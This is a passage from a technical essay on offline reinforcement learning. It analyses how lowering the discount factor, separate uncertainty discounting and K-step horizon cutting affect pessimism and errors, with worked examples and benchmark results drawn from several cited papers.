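How can a lower γ be pessimism at all, when it shrinks the propagated uncertainty U and so makes an agent that subtracts β√U subtract less? The answer is that U measures how far off a value estimate may be, while the adversary lowers the estimate itself. The machine with p = 0.99 and 1,000 observations shows both effects:

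| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 50.3 | 16.8 |
| Standard deviation (first order) | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Value lowered by one standard deviation | 42.4 | 16.0 |

Lowering γ removes about 7 units of uncertainty and 33 units of value. If the owner gets a one-off offer of 20 for the machine, an agent with γ = 0.99 and β = 1 keeps the machine, while an agent with γ = 0.95 sells it even at β = 0. More data would bring the first agent's lowered estimate close to the estimated value. It would not correct the second agent's estimate of 16.8, which is low because the agent discounts away most of the future. The second agent becomes less pessimistic only if the designer raises γ as data accumulate.

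This pessimism can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose an action brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 10 after 50 steps. At γ = 0.99 the discounted loss is 6.05, so the agent refuses. At γ = 0.95 it is only 0.77, so the agent accepts. The decision changes at a γ of about 0.955. Accepting is rational against the adversary because the chance of 50 steps without a redirection is only 13 per cent. The adversary will probably have sent the agent to the worst state before the loss arrives, whether or not the agent took the gain. By contrast, a penalty on uncertainty would lower the action's score further if the agent were unsure of the size of the delayed loss.

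The bound on the loss doesn't rule this mistake out. The fourth step of its derivation requires that rewards are never negative. In a task that never ends, adding 10 to every reward meets that requirement without changing the best policy, but it raises the largest reward to 11 and makes the bound eleven times as large.

Hu and colleagues derive a further guarantee for an agent with no other source of pessimism. If ε shrinks as 1/√N, the loss is at most of order Hₑ²/√N. However, their proof covers an algorithm that can choose a different ε for each state-action pair, as long as the average over the data stays within a limit. They describe the differences between this and a single lower γ as technical. Those differences seem more serious in the earlier case of spurious correlation, because a single lower γ doesn't change the ranking of the estimates, so the agent still picks one of the barely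 tried bad actions nearly every time.

### Results on robot benchmarks

To test the method on small, messy datasets, Hu and colleagues took 50 trajectories by a moderately skilled policy from D4RL and mixed in up to 100 fragments of random behaviour as noise. They trained three offline methods. BCQ restricts the agent to actions that resemble recorded ones, TD3+BC adds a term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions, and COMBO learns a model of the environment and lowers the values of simulated states and actions. Each table cell gives the score at γ = 0.99 and then at the lower γ, averaged over three seeds. The lower γ was 0.95, except for BCQ and COMBO on Hopper, where it was 0.9. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot.

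| Task and noisy trajectories | BCQ | TD3+BC | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, none | 59.6 → 51.5 | 62.0 → 52.2 | 26.1 → 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 | 18.6 → 52.1 | 2.1 → 46.6 | 13.3 → 70.7 |
| Hopper, none | 52.8 → 40.3 | 52.5 → 51.0 | 1.5 → 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.0 → 41.6 | 1.5 → 46.3 | 1.3 → 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, none | 40.2 → 42.1 | 45.3 → 46.9 | 32.6 → 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 100 | 35.4 → 36.4 | 47.3 → 46.1 | 30.0 → 29.3 |

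The lower γ gave the higher score in 24 of 36 comparisons, including the runs with 10 and 50 noisy trajectories. For BCQ and TD3+BC, it mainly prevented scores from collapsing. With γ at 0.99, TD3+BC's score on Walker2d fell from 60.9 with 10 noisy trajectories to 4.3 with 50. With γ at 0.95, it stayed between 45 and 53 at every noise level. With clean data, the lower γ lowered TD3+BC's score by about ten points. COMBO's scores improved on Walker2d and Hopper at every noise level but always got worse on HalfCheetah.

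The gains are large, but the theory doesn't explain why noise does so much damage. Adding random trajectories cannot remove data about the best policy's path, so the guarantee for the clean data still holds for the noisy data, apart from a logarithmic term. The collapse must come from something in the trained agents that the theorem leaves out. TD3+BC imitates recorded actions, including the random ones. Errors can also feed back through a network's own targets. If each round of updates multiplies an error by 1.03 before discounting, the error grows without limit at γ = 0.99 (a factor of 1.02) and shrinks toward zero at γ = 0.95 (a factor of 0.98). A lower γ would then prevent the collapse by keeping value estimates stable, which has little to do with overfitting or adversaries.

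A test of data size fits the theory better. Hu and colleagues kept 100 noisy trajectories and varied the number of good ones from 0 to 1,000. The best γ for TD3+BC, within a range of 0.89 to 0.99, rose with the number of trajectories. The best γ was also higher when TD3+BC imitated the data more strongly, as expected if a lower γ and stronger imitation limit the same errors.

For the pessimistic effect, they used the full D4RL datasets and SAC-N, a version of soft actor-critic with N critics. With two critics on HalfCheetah, going from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score on all five datasets, from 48.7 to 65.1 on one and from 0.6 to 28.1 on another. On Hopper, SAC-N with 50 critics still scored only 8 to 23 at the lower γ. The most striking results came from expert data on a simulated robot hand, also with 50 critics:

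| Task | γ = 0.99 | Lower γ |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 3.6 | 97.1 |
| Door | 2.2 | 106.4 |
| Hammer | 65.5 | 100.6 |
| Relocate | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The lower γ was 0.9 for the door task and 0.95 for the others. Hu and colleagues present these runs as a test of a lower γ with no other pessimism. But SAC-N normally trains its critics on the lowest of their N estimates, which is already pessimistic, strongly so with 50 critics. The lowest of 50 normally distributed estimates lies about 2.25 standard deviations below their mean. If the agent subtracts that much at every step, the total is 225 standard deviations at γ = 0.99 and 45 at γ = 0.95. The rise from 3.6 to 97.1 could therefore mean that the lower γ reduced excessive pessimism, the opposite of the proposed explanation. Runs that used the critics' average instead of their minimum would help decide between the two explanations.

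EVL, another offline method, scored 86.7 at γ = 0.98 and 87.4 at γ = 0.99 in the small antmaze task, 73.6 and 71.0 in the medium one, and 45.7 and 37.8 in the large one. Only the difference in the large maze is clearly larger than the spread between seeds. The lower γ helped most there, even though the goal is furthest away. When the only reward lies at the goal, the shortest reliable route is best at any γ between 0 and 1. Lowering γ shrinks the value of every route without changing their order, so the agent loses little as long as it can still tell the values apart.

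Hu and colleagues also ran a tabular test on a 30 × 30 grid, where a lower γ brought value estimates closer to the true values at γₑ = 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent overestimates values when it relies on actions missing from the data, and a lower γ brings all values down. Subtracting a constant from every estimate could also reduce the measured error without changing the agent's decisions.

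### The same reduction everywhere

A lower γ applies equally to every state and action, however much data the agent has about each. Hu and colleagues call the method coarse for this reason and think this coarseness explains why the best offline algorithms still outperform it.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek had already noticed a related problem in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They studied temporal-difference learning, in which the agent repeatedly moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′). A little algebra turns an update at 0.95 into one at 0.99:

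r + 0.95V(s′) − V(s) = 0.96 × [1.042r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.042V(s)]

The new update has slightly larger rewards, a slightly smaller step, and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. The pull acts each time the state appears in the data, so it is weakest on rarely visited states, whose estimates are least reliable. In the paper's experiments, a lower γ helped less when the data were very unevenly spread.

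Rathnam and colleagues express the same problem as a number of imaginary observations. An agent that mixes its estimated transitions with a fixed distribution behaves as if it had seen extra transitions drawn from that distribution. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to 0.042 imaginary observations for every real one, so a well-studied action gets far more of them than a barely tried one. Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularisation where there are more data. Measured by its weight in the final estimate, the regularisation is in fact equal everywhere, at 4 per cent, but a sensible rule would give it less weight as real data accumulate:

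| Real observations | Imaginary ones implied by γ = 0.95 | Their weight | Weight of 10 imaginary ones | Weight under the rule below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 4% | 50% | 44% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 4% | 1% | 0.8% |

The last column uses a rule that Rathnam and colleagues derive by minimising the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities. The weight is C/(C + n), where n is the number of real observations and C depends on how random the transition is. For an action that leads to five of ten states with equal probability, C is 8. For a transition with only one possible outcome, C is 0, so the weight is also 0.

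They compared the methods on small simulated problems, with 5,000 datasets for each. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, and in a six-state task where the agent must swim against a current to reach the larger reward, a fixed number of imaginary observations gave clearly better policies than a lower γ. The two methods performed about equally in a 4 × 4 grid and in a simulator of cancer chemotherapy. When every state-action pair had the same amount of data, the two methods gave identical policies, as the theorem requires. The rule with varying weights came close to the best fixed setting or beat it, without any tuning.

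The rule requires an estimate of the same transition probabilities it is meant to correct. When Rathnam and colleagues adapted it to agents that learn Q without a model, it did worse than the model-based methods, partly because accurate estimates of individual action values don't guarantee that the actions are ranked correctly. The rule also isn't pessimistic. It pulls estimates towards an average, which can raise the value of an unfamiliar action as easily as lower it.

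### Horizons that vary from state to state

An obvious refinement is to lower γ only where data are scarce, but this is not equivalent to redirecting the agent more often from those states. Rathnam and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only while the redirection term is the same for every state and action, and varying ε makes that term differ.

A local reduction of γ can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 uses 0.95 for one unfamiliar action. If the next state is worth 50, the action loses 2 units of value, which penalizes it. If the next state is worth −50, the action gains 2 units, and the agent prefers it to an otherwise identical familiar action. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged when γ is fixed but can change it when γ varies, so the designer has to make sure that future values are positive before using a local reduction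 to make the agent cautious.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study a case where there is a clear reason for the horizon to vary. They separate the states that an agent can influence from inputs that it cannot. A hospital that allocates beds in a pandemic, for example, controls its wards but not the arrival of patients. They assume that the agent knows everything except how the inputs change, and that rewards are again between 0 and 1. Their bound then reads

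loss ≤ H_B − h + (h − 1) × e × D

Here H_B is the horizon of the Blackwell discount factor, beyond which the best policy stops changing. The error e is how wrong the agent's forecast of the next input can be, and D is an upper bound on how much an input can change long-run value. If a surge of patients has only a brief effect, D stays about the same as h grows. With e = 0.1 and D = 5, eD is 0.5 and the full horizon gives the best bound. If a surge fills the wards for months, D grows with h, the second part of the bound grows roughly as h², and an intermediate horizon can be best again.

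Forecasts may be good for some inputs and poor for others, so Lefebvre and Durand define a separate best discount factor for each input. They prove that inputs with similar long-run consequences have similar best discount factors, which suggests that a designer could set γ for groups of inputs instead of one at a time. The proof assumes that the loss is a strongly convex function of γ, a smooth U shape with a single lowest point. This cannot be exactly true for one dataset and finitely many policies, because γ affects the loss only through the policy the agent chooses. The loss stays constant until that policy changes, and then it jumps. The assumption is more plausible for a loss averaged over many possible datasets, but an offline agent has only one dataset to set its horizons from.

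## Giving uncertainty its own discount factor

A lower γ shrinks the value of distant rewards along with the uncertainty about them. In the machine example, going from 0.99 to 0.95 removed about 7 units of uncertainty and 33 units of value. A designer who wants only the first effect can leave γ alone and discount uncertainty separately, by an uncertainty discount factor γᵤ. The agent then learns value from the ordinary Bellman equation and, alongside it, a separately discounted U:

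U now = local uncertainty now + γᵤ² × expected U at the next step

The agent combines value and U only when it compares actions, using value − β√U. QU-SAC already trains separate networks for value and U, so giving U its own discount factor would only require changing one number.

A penalty inside the Bellman equation, like MOPO's, cannot have its own discount factor, because γ discounts it along with the reward. Separate recursions for reward and uncertainty make a difference only if their discount factors differ or the agent combines the results nonlinearly, such as by taking a square root. Adding two value functions with the same γ and policy gives the same result as a single recursion on reward plus bonus.

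### Separate values for exploration

The idea comes from research on exploration. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) describes an agent with one value function for rewards from the environment and another for an exploration bonus. The agent starts with a model in which every action leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest reward forever. The model counts this outcome as one observation, so after nine real trials of an action, its probability has fallen to one in ten. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of the two values.

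Szita and Lőrincz credit earlier work with separating reward values from exploration values, and they list the practical advantages. Changing the weight on exploration takes effect immediately, and setting it to zero turns exploration off. The reward values can also settle while the exploration values are still changing. But their algorithm uses the same γ for both value functions.

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to keep the bonus separate from the reward. An agent whose reward includes a bonus learns the best policy for the wrong task until the bonus fades. They tested this on a 40 × 40 grid, where every agent started with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. The agent with a bonus in its reward kept exploring when it should have gone to the goal. Their own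 agent, which trained one policy on the reward and another on the bonus, learned to reach the goal as fast as an agent with no bonus, although it explored much more during training. Again, both policies used the same γ.

The bias would be worse for a pessimistic offline agent, because its penalty shrinks only with new data and the agent gets none. If the agent keeps U separate, the designer can still get an undistorted estimate of the policy's reward.

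### Random Network Distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used two discount factors in an agent for Atari games. The agent measures novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first network's output on screens the agent has seen. The novelty bonus is the prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. Because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, random events in the game do not by themselves keep the bonus high.

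Burda and colleagues originally separated the value functions so that the game reward could stop counting at "game over" while novelty continued into the next game. If novelty stopped too, the agent could learn to avoid a difficult jump towards an unexplored room. If the game reward continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. Having two value functions also allowed a different discount factor for each reward. When the agent updates its policy, it adds up how much better than expected an action turned out for game reward and for novelty. It does not compare two separate scores each time it acts.

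"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compared discount factors on the game Montezuma's Revenge. Raising the discount factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999, while keeping the novelty bonus at 0.99, greatly improved the score. Raising the novelty bonus's discount factor to 0.999 as well made the score worse. The paper therefore used 0.999 for reward and 0.99 for novelty. These give effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps, or about 67 and 7 seconds of play, since the agent makes about 15 decisions per second. In the main comparison, the agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning method without a novelty bonus and 4,753 for an average human.

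The comparison of discount factors is less reliable than that final score. It averaged results over five random seeds, and when Burda and colleagues reran the best setting with ten other seeds and newer code, the results differed greatly. They suspect that single choices, such as going left or right from the first room, largely determine a run's outcome.

When the agent received no game reward, it explored more rooms with novelty discounted at 0.999 than at 0.99, so the longer horizon hurt only when novelty had to compete with reward. A larger bonus could explain the harm, since a horizon ten times longer can make the total bonus ten times larger, but the agent divides the bonus by the standard deviation of its discounted total, which should remove much of that growth. Another possible cause is that novelty disappears as the agent explores, so a forecast of novelty 1,000 steps ahead is often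 out of date before the agent arrives. An offline agent's uncertainty doesn't have this problem, because its data stay the same.

Giving each stream its own value function did not help by itself. When both streams ended at "game over" and both discount factors were 0.99, one value function did slightly better than two. An agent of the same kind in *When should agents explore?* (2021) has a separate value output for novelty but uses the same discount factor, 0.997, for both streams.

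A short novelty horizon may also have contributed to a failure that Burda and colleagues describe. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones. It rarely did, because the incentive was too small. If the rooms behind those doors are 300 steps away, their novelty has a weight of 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.74 at 0.999.

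### DORA and the case for looking further ahead

Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, found the opposite trend over a lower range of discount factors. Their agent learns ordinary values and, in parallel, the values of an imaginary copy of the task with no rewards. Every value in the copy starts at 1, although the correct value is 0, so whatever remains of the 1 shows how much the agent has yet to learn. With a learning rate α, each visit changes this exploration value E by

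new E = (1−α) × old E + α × γᵤ × E of the next action

If γᵤ = 0, E after n visits is (1−α)ⁿ, so it only encodes the visit count. If γᵤ is higher, E also stays high when the actions that follow are unfamiliar. For example, if α = 0.1, γᵤ = 0.9 and every visit to an action leads to something the agent has never tried, E is still 0.93 after ten visits. At γᵤ = 0, a single visit would lower it to 0.9.

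Choshen and colleagues tested discount factors from 0 to 0.9 on a small task in which the agent must cross a bridge, and the agent learned faster with higher ones. They added the bonus to the reward here, so γ discounted it a second time. The comparison was cleaner in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, because the agent used E only to choose actions. It did better with γᵤ = 0.99 than with γᵤ = 0.

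They also compared E with the error in the ordinary value estimates on the bridge. After equal numbers of visits, these estimates were much less accurate for some actions than for others, but actions with the same E had about the same relative error. An uncertainty measure that leaves out the future therefore misses part of the error in a long-run value.

These results are compatible with those of Burda and colleagues, who compared only discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999. Together, the two sets of results suggest that an exploring agent should look some way ahead for novelty, but not necessarily as far as it looks for reward.

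### When discounting removes the benefit of information

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, provide evidence on what happens if a designer shortens the shared horizon instead. They tested agents that know how their environment works but not which hidden state it is in. Their agent adds the expected information gain from each observation to its reward, with a fixed weight of 1 derived from theory. They compared it with a planner that looks equally far ahead but values only reward.

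In the diagnosis task, the agent can run two kinds of test before choosing among four conditions. Each test is 80 per cent accurate and gives a reward of −1. The reward is 10 for a correct diagnosis and −50 for a wrong one. In the bandit task, the agent inspects four options before picking one, and in the Tiger task it listens before opening one of two doors. The table shows how many percentage points the information bonus added to the success rate.

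| γ | Diagnosis | Bandit | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.6 | −4.8 | +0.4 |
| 0.95 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.99 | +7.0 | +22.0 | −0.6 |
| 1.00 | +7.8 | +16.2 | +0.4 |

With 500 episodes per agent, all the gaps at γ = 0.90 and 0.95 could be chance, but the gains at 0.99 and above in the diagnosis and bandit tasks are too large for that. Cooper and Velasquez describe performance as robust to γ in their methods section, but they conclude from this sweep that the bonus needs a γ of at least 0.99 in tasks with several kinds of observation.

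Their explanation is that discounting cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs, but this does not fit the numbers well. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, while in the diagnosis task the agent needs about ten tests and looks only three steps ahead. The loss from delaying the reward is a more likely cause. One more test postpones a reward of up to 10, which lowers its discounted value by up to 0.5 at γ = 0.95 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99. An 80 per cent accurate test provides at most 0.19 units of information, so the bonus can outweigh this loss only when γ is above about 0.98.

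If the damage came from discounting the reward, a separate discount factor for information would not have restored the benefit. The study used one γ for both reward and information, so it cannot settle this. It does give a reason to keep γ high and make any adjustment in how uncertainty is handled.

### From bonus to penalty

All of this evidence comes from exploration. A pessimistic agent can use the same two recursions and subtract the result. The arithmetic for independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, is as follows when γ = 0.99:

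| Steps ahead | Weight of an error at γᵤ = 0.99 | Weight at γᵤ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| All steps combined | 7.1σ | 2.3σ |

Giving uncertainty its own discount factor, γᵤ, makes the scale of the penalty depend much less on the reward horizon. When γ rises to 0.999, the combined uncertainty grows to 22.4σ if γᵤ rises with it, but remains 2.3σ if γᵤ stays at 0.9. In the earlier QU-SAC calculation, the penalty rose from 10 to 112 per cent of the value as the effective horizon grew from 10 to 1,000. With γᵤ fixed at 0.9, it would stay at 10 per cent, so the designer would not have to retune β for each horizon.

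When transitions are uncertain, the reward horizon still affects the penalty through the local term, which depends on the value of the next state. The machine that runs until it breaks down shows how much of the problem remains. Each cell gives √U and its share of the machine's value after 1,000 observations:

| | γ = p = 0.99 | γ = p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude local bound, γᵤ = γ | 18.2 (36%) | 577 (115%) |
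| Crude local bound, γᵤ = 0.9 | 7.0 (14%) | 72 (14%) |
| Independent visits, γᵤ = γ | 0.91 (2%) | 9.1 (2%) |
| Independent visits, γᵤ = 0.9 | 0.35 (0.7%) | 1.1 (0.2%) |
| One unknown p at every visit (first order) | 7.9 (16%) | 250 (50%) |

With the crude bound, fixing γᵤ makes the penalty grow in proportion to H instead of H^1.5. The penalty stays at 14 per cent of the value, so a longer horizon no longer makes the agent give up the machine. But the actual uncertainty rises from 16 to 50 per cent of the value, and the penalty no longer follows the growth in uncertainty, including this real increase.

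### What the penalty no longer measures

With γᵤ below γ, U is no longer the variance of the value that the agent maximises. If only the rewards are uncertain, U is the variance of the value computed with γᵤ instead of γ. The agent then maximises reward over 100 steps but accounts for errors over only 10. Luis and colleagues' result that U equals the true variance no longer applies, and neither does O'Donoghue and colleagues' guarantee that U is at least as large as the true variance.

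If errors are normally distributed, subtracting one true standard deviation from the value estimate puts it below the true value 84 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, γᵤ = 0.9 and equal errors at every step, subtracting √U does so only 63 per cent of the time. Raising β from 1 to 3.1 would restore the 84 per cent, but if the only error were 30 steps ahead, β would have to be 17. No single β corrects the penalty for every plan, because the shortfall depends on how far ahead the errors are.

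For the same reason, a lower γᵤ can reverse an agent's ranking of two actions. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 50 and an immediate error with standard deviation 2. Action B has an estimated value of 51 and an error with standard deviation 10 that occurs 30 steps ahead.

| Setting | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, γᵤ = 0.99 | 48.0 | 43.6 | A |
| β = 0.32, γᵤ = 0.99 | 49.4 | 48.6 | A |
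| β = 1, γᵤ = 0.9 | 48.0 | 50.6 | B |

The middle row lowers β just enough to give the same total penalty as γᵤ = 0.9 when every step is equally uncertain. The agent still chooses A, because a lower β shrinks all penalties by the same factor and leaves B's penalty 3.7 times as large as A's. Below a β of about 0.19 the agent switches to B, but only because B's higher estimate then outweighs its larger penalty. With γᵤ = 0.9, B's penalty is about a fifth of A's, so the agent treats B as the safer action even though B has the larger error.

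So a designer who thinks all penalties are too large should lower β. Lowering γᵤ makes sense only if distant errors in particular deserve less weight, which could be the case if the agent will gather more data on the way or can turn back when it gets close.

Lowering γᵤ does less damage than lowering γ in one respect. In the earlier example of a gain of 1 now and a loss of 10 after 50 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 refuses the trade whatever γᵤ is, because γᵤ doesn't reduce the expected loss in its value estimate. A lower γᵤ does nearly eliminate the extra margin for not knowing how large the loss will be. If the loss has a standard deviation of 10, that margin falls from 6.1 to 0.05.

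### Plans that fail on arrival

An agent with two discount factors can also abandon its own earlier plans. Suppose it can take a guaranteed reward of 3 now or walk for 30 steps to a gate. The reward beyond the gate has an estimated value of 8 and a standard deviation of 10, and turning back at the gate earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, γᵤ = 0.9 and β = 1, the route through the gate scores 5.9 − 0.4 = 5.5 at the start, so the agent sets off. At the gate, neither term is discounted, and the score is 8 − 10 = −2. This is less than the 0 for turning back, so the agent turns back.

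With γᵤ = 0.99, the route scores 5.9 − 7.4 = −1.5 at the start, and the agent takes the 3. The agent with γᵤ = 0.9 would also take the 3 if its recursions followed the action it will choose at the gate, because it would then predict that it will retreat. But it would give up a route that it scores at 5.5 at the start. The square root can cause a milder conflict even with one discount factor, because an error adds less to the penalty when the agent combines it with other errors than when it is the only one.

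In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe the general problem that when an agent mixes values computed with several discount factors and applies the same rule afresh at every step, its policy may not be the best one for any fixed objective. They study agents that mix discount factors to imitate hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls quickly at first and slowly later. To solve the problem, they keep the original objective and adjust the mixing weights as time passes.

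This time-consistent agent beat the inconsistent one in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. It still did better when the inconsistent agent also received the time as an input. The test used three seeds per game and several discount factors for reward, so it supports the general point about consistency but does not measure the harm from a separate γᵤ.

The same correction would make a pessimistic agent consistent, but also less cautious as an episode goes on. After t steps, the agent would multiply its penalty by (γᵤ/γ)ᵗ. At the gate, after 30 steps, this factor is 0.06, so the penalty falls from 10 to 0.6 and the agent goes through as planned. The agent would apply the same factor to any unknown it met at that step, even one outside the plan, which few designers would want.

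Moghimi and colleagues find a related effect in agents that are averse to risk, meaning the spread of returns rather than a lack of data. If the agent judges the total outcome from the start and its utility function is smooth, its best decisions approach those of a risk-neutral agent over time. This happens because discounting shrinks the remaining stakes, and a smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over small changes. For one common measure of risk, they bound the loss from ignoring risk after a given step, and the bound shrinks with the square of the discount weight. At γ = 0.99, it falls to 13 per cent of its initial size after 100 steps and 2 per cent after 200. Caution can therefore fade with time even under a single discount factor, but γ then fixes the rate, so the designer can't set it separately with γᵤ.

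The exploration results are a poor guide to choosing γᵤ for a penalty, because a short uncertainty horizon affects explorers and offline agents differently. An explorer that overlooks novelty 30 steps away may still come across it later and use what it learns to improve its estimates. An offline agent cannot correct its estimates that way. If the route to the unknown is open, the offline agent can still turn around when the penalty becomes large, though it will have wasted the trip. If the route is a one-way passage 30 steps long, the agent has to decide at the entrance, where γᵤ = 0.9 gives the unknown at the far end a weight of 0.04.

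## Cutting the horizon: fixed limits and stopping by uncertainty

A low γᵤ gradually reduces the weight of distant errors, while a cut-off after a fixed number of steps, K, removes them completely. Researchers describe any such cut-off as shortening the horizon, but it leads to very different behaviour depending on where the designer applies it. If it applies only to the sum of uncertainties, the agent still counts every reward. If it applies to a rollout, a simulated run inside the agent's own model, the agent usually replaces the missing steps with a learned value estimate, as DreamerV3 does after step 15. If it applies to the objective, the agent ignores every reward after the cut-off.

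### Counting uncertainty for K steps

If the reward errors are independent, each with standard deviation σ, adding up only the first K of them gives

variance = σ² × (1 − γ²ᴷ)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, a cut-off at K = 10 reduces the standard deviation from 7.1σ to 3.0σ, and the agent treats everything beyond step 10 as certain. At γ = 0.999, the cut-off reduces it from 22.4σ to 3.1σ, so the penalty hardly depends on the reward horizon. If all the errors are identical, the cut-off reduces the total at γ = 0.99 from 100σ to 9.6σ.

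An uncertainty discount factor γᵤ of 0.944 would also give a total of 3.0σ, but it spreads the weight differently. An error nine steps away has a weight of 0.91 with the cut-off and 0.60 with γᵤ. One step further, the weights are 0 and 0.56. The sudden drop with the cut-off can make an agent abandon its plans. In the earlier example, an agent walks 30 steps to a gate, and the reward beyond it has an estimated value of 8 and a standard deviation of 10. With K = 10 and β = 1, the agent sets off as if that reward were certain. After 20 steps, the plan's score is 7.2. One step later, the error comes within range and the score falls to −1.8, so the agent turns round if it can.

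The reward horizon still affects the penalty through the local term, as it does with a low γᵤ. With the crude local bound and K = 10, the penalty is 18 per cent of the machine's value at H = 100 and 20 per cent at H = 1,000. This small rise does not reflect the real growth in uncertainty, and a fixed γᵤ has much the same problem.

A fixed limit of K steps is also harder to build into an agent than a separate γᵤ, which needs only one estimate of U. With a fixed limit, U with k steps left depends on U with k−1 steps left, so the agent must learn K separate estimates or add up the local terms along simulated runs.

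### Errors that build up from one update to the next

Value estimates have their own K-step version. Ordinary one-step learning relies on the estimate for the very next state, whereas a K-step target first adds up K recorded rewards:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᴷ × estimated value after K steps

With K-step targets, the agent still counts every reward but builds fewer estimates on top of one another. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that these chains of estimates are a main reason offline learning fails on long tasks. If every update adds a bias b in the same direction, the total bias is b/(1−γ) for one-step targets and b/(1−γᴷ) for K-step targets. At γ = 0.999, that is 1,000b for one-step targets and about 20b for K = 50.

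To test the idea, they built a combination lock, a row of states that each have one right and one wrong action. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, without discounting. In the longest lock, information about the end takes about 4,100 one-step updates to reach the first state, but only 64 of the 64-step updates. With a bias of 0.1 per update, the estimate for the first state would be off by about 410 with one-step updates and 6.4 with 64-step updates.

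The one-step learner's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much less accurate, and its errors grew with the distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate and more slowly changing targets helped little or not at all.

The success rates may exaggerate the benefit. Each learner had its own dataset, and in the 64-step data a wrong action is always followed by 63 more wrong ones. A single mistake in the first state really adds only one step, but the 64-step target counts it as 64. This makes the right action much easier for the 64-step learner to identify. The value errors are better evidence, because Park and colleagues measured them against the true number of steps left.

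These errors also differ from the epistemic uncertainty that U measures. The lock's data cover every state and action, so almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, but the values are still wrong. Even if an agent calculated U perfectly, subtracting it would barely change the values, so the errors would remain.

### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task an arm has to move eight cubes into place, in two it has to solve a puzzle by pressing buttons, and in the last a humanoid has to cross a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Networks up to 35 times as large did not fix this.

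One of those methods, SAC+BC, combines soft actor-critic with a term that keeps the policy close to recorded actions. Using K-step targets, with K set to 25 or 50 and the networks unchanged, substantially improved its final results on many tasks. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, also shortens the policy's horizon. It proposes 32 subgoals K steps ahead, picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates recorded behaviour to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all of them.

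The table gives success rates in per cent after one million of the five million training steps.

| Method | What it shortens | Cubes, 1 billion transitions | Puzzle with 20 buttons, 1 million | Same puzzle, 10 million | Same puzzle, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| SAC+BC with K-step targets | Value learning | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Imitation with subgoals | The policy | 20 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
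| SHARSA | Both | 20 | 0 | 77 | 91 |

On the cubes, K-step targets alone achieved nothing, while imitation with subgoals, which estimates no values, did as well as SHARSA. So accumulated value errors can't fully explain the failures. On the puzzle, the two remedies worked only together, at least at this stage of training.

With one million transitions, all three shortened-horizon methods scored 0 on the puzzle, while ordinary SAC+BC scored 15. In the experiments described earlier, by contrast, a lower γ helped most when data were scarce. A possible explanation is that a lower γ mainly limits errors from missing data, while K-step targets mainly limit errors that more data would not remove. But half-trained agents on one puzzle are weak evidence for this.

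K-step targets can also undervalue a good first action, because the K rewards come from whatever the recorded policy did, including any poor actions that followed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within each short segment.

### A loss just beyond the cut-off

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct tasks in which shortening the horizon leads to the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In the simplest task, the agent chooses at every step between a greedy action with reward 1 and a patient action with reward 0. Choosing the greedy action even once sets a flag. The episode ends one step after the last choice, and the agent then receives a reward of −M if the flag is set.

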